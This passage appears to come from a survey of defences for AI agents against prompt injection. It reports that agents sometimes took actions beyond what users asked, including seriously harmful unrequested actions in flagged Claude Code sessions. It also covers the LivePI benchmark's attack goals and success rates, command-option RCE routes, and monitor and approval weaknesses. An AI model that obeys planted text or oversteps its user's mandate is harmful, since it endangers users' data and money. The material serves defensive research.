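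The attacker plants no text for the model to read, so this isn't prompt injection. It is still relevant to pinning because Anthropic had already limited outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), it did so in May, after an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, had let them send Claude any prompt. The restriction made the newer flaw less dangerous, but a fixed task can still run when the user hasn't asked for it. Checking more arguments wouldn't fix that. The software has to verify that the click came from the user, which is a case of what Santos-Grueiro calls invocation authority.

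By default, the user must approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs silently. The attack also requires the user to have installed a malicious extension. OffSeq, a vulnerability tracker, records that Anthropic acknowledged the report and was treating it as part of a broader issue. The version current on 7 July 2026 still had the flaw.

### Commands approved by name

Coding agents often have a list of commands that they can run without asking. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that an attacker could run their own code (remote code execution, or RCE) through two popular agents with such lists. A third agent instead gave each command its own *handler*, a small program that validates the model's input, but it had a similar weakness. Approving a command by name gives weak protection if its options are unrestricted, because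 an option can change what the command does. Trail of Bits considers it impractical to filter out every dangerous option, since common tools have hundreds of options.

Trail of Bits mainly recommends a sandbox that limits which files and network connections a command can reach. The sandbox works even if nobody anticipated the particular combination of options. If a sandbox isn't possible, Trail of Bits recommends handlers that put a separator before any text the model supplies, so the command treats that text as a plain value and not as an option.

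The separator resembles a parameterised SQL query and has the same limit. It prevents a file name from acting as an option but doesn't check that the file is the one the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an alternative to sandboxing for the company's coding agent, notes that each new capability needs its own sandbox configuration and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. For example, a sandbox that permits calls to the bank would also permit a payment to Mallory.

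### LivePI

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested agents under conditions closer to everyday use. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a computer and its owner's accounts, on a real virtual machine and connected it to working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Any email the agent sent was delivered, and any transfer it made moved real currency.

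The benchmark has 169 cases, and the attacker has one of five goals:

- Find wallet credentials and email them to an outsider.
- Turn off the firewall and automatic security updates.
- Download and run the attacker's program.
- Send an outsider a summary of private email.
- Transfer cryptocurrency.

An attack counts as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. A language model judged this, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records. These are the attack success rates, by where the planted text appeared, with the number of cases in brackets:

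| Model | Group chats (15) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Links to code repositories (4) | Public code-sharing posts (50) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

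The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. Of the 18 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Without the group chats, Claude's rate would be about 2%, while Gemini's would still be about 23%.

The group-chat failures came at least partly from the software around the model. OpenClaw labelled tool results as tool results, but it labelled messages from anyone in a group as coming from the user, so the models were following what looked like their user's instructions. An argument pin could fail for the same reason. If a rule accepts any account number in the user's request, and the software labels a stranger's message as the user's, the rule would accept the stranger's account number. ROPE and PACT both trust values from the user, so they would need a more reliable way to identify the user than OpenClaw's label.

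Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two layers. The first layer searches incoming text for patterns typical of prompt injection and passes its findings to the second, but doesn't block any tools itself. Before each tool call runs, the second layer allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review, based on the tool, its arguments, the first layer's findings and whether the session has already taken in suspicious content. Its rules include standard ones for dangerous commands and seven that the researchers wrote for this set-up, such as restricting access to wallet credentials.

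With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced attack success from 27.2% to 0%. On 123 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, it sent 8 of 899 tool calls to review and blocked one. It rarely interrupted the agent, but the seven custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks. An agent with access to more sensitive accounts would need more rules and would probably stop more often.

The 0% also comes from a narrow test. Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules for LivePI's own attacks and tested them with only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped when the defence sent it to a person, so the result holds in practice only if that person rejects the attack.

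### How carefully people review tool calls

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence on how users respond to approval prompts, using data from Claude Code. The agent used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

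In a more informative experiment from the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, in which a language model decides whether to allow each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). People caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943.

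The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic has a stake in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. Even so, a much more careful group of users could still miss most of the dangerous commands. A changed account number would probably be harder to notice, because a payment prompt with Mallory's number looks as ordinary as one with BillPay's.

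People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that a few substantial questions work better than a long series of small ones. A permission request for a payment could show the account number alongside its source. Anthropic's experiment didn't test requests of this kind.

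Constant permission prompts also lead people to switch them off. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

### Replacing the person with a model

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic says it withholds tool results from the reviewer because they may contain planted text, and withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the reviewer to approve a bad call. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

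Hiding tool results from the reviewer makes argument substitution harder to detect. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. In the bill example, the reviewer would see an account number but not the bill, so it would have no basis for preferring BillPay's account to Mallory's. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against planted text. ToolFence's judge works under a similar restriction, but a separate program checks the values afterwards.

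In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A request to tidy up a code change, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

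The prompt-injection results look much better. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% without auto mode, so this test offers little evidence about how much auto mode's reviewer helped. A reviewer's effect is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. The attacks had been optimised against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks designed for the newer systems might succeed more often.

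Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users who choose different modes may do different kinds of work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. These figures include the agent's own mistakes and cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't estimates of how often prompt injection happens.

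### Taking capabilities away

A different response is to ensure that a misled agent can't do much harm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily get an agent with all three capabilities to find private data and send it out. His example from May 2025 is a set of GitHub tools that could read public issues, read private repositories and propose code changes. The GitLost workflow combined the same three capabilities a year later.

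Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks this kind of theft, even if nobody recognises the planted text or checks the tool arguments. For example, an agent that reads public issues and replies to them is much safer if it can't open private repositories. The third capability, sending information out, is the hardest to remove completely, because information can leave through a web request, a link that the user clicks or, as in CamoLeak, an image.

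The trifecta is a rule about stolen data, so it doesn't cover the payment to Mallory, which needs no secret and sends the attacker only money. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison also discusses, describes six ways of building safer agents and gives a broader principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with consequences. Dongol's rule of revoking an agent's tools after it reads such text is a strict version of this principle, and the dual-LLM pattern, in which the model that reads the text has no tools, is a looser one.

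The broader principle would stop the payment to Mallory, but an agent that follows it strictly can't pay a bill after reading it. A developer could have one agent read the bill and report the amount, and another pay only companies the user has already saved. This would work for a regular electricity bill, but the user would have to add each new company personally. The principle restricts an email assistant even more, because answering email requires access to private messages, text from strangers and the ability to reply. Willison also points out that these patterns are for developers and don't help users who combine tools from different companies themselves.

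Better models and automatic reviewers might make such sacrifices unnecessary. In his response to Anthropic's August results, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious program that a software package presents as a normal part of its setup. He would still rather find a productive way to run agents without access to tools or data that could cause harm.
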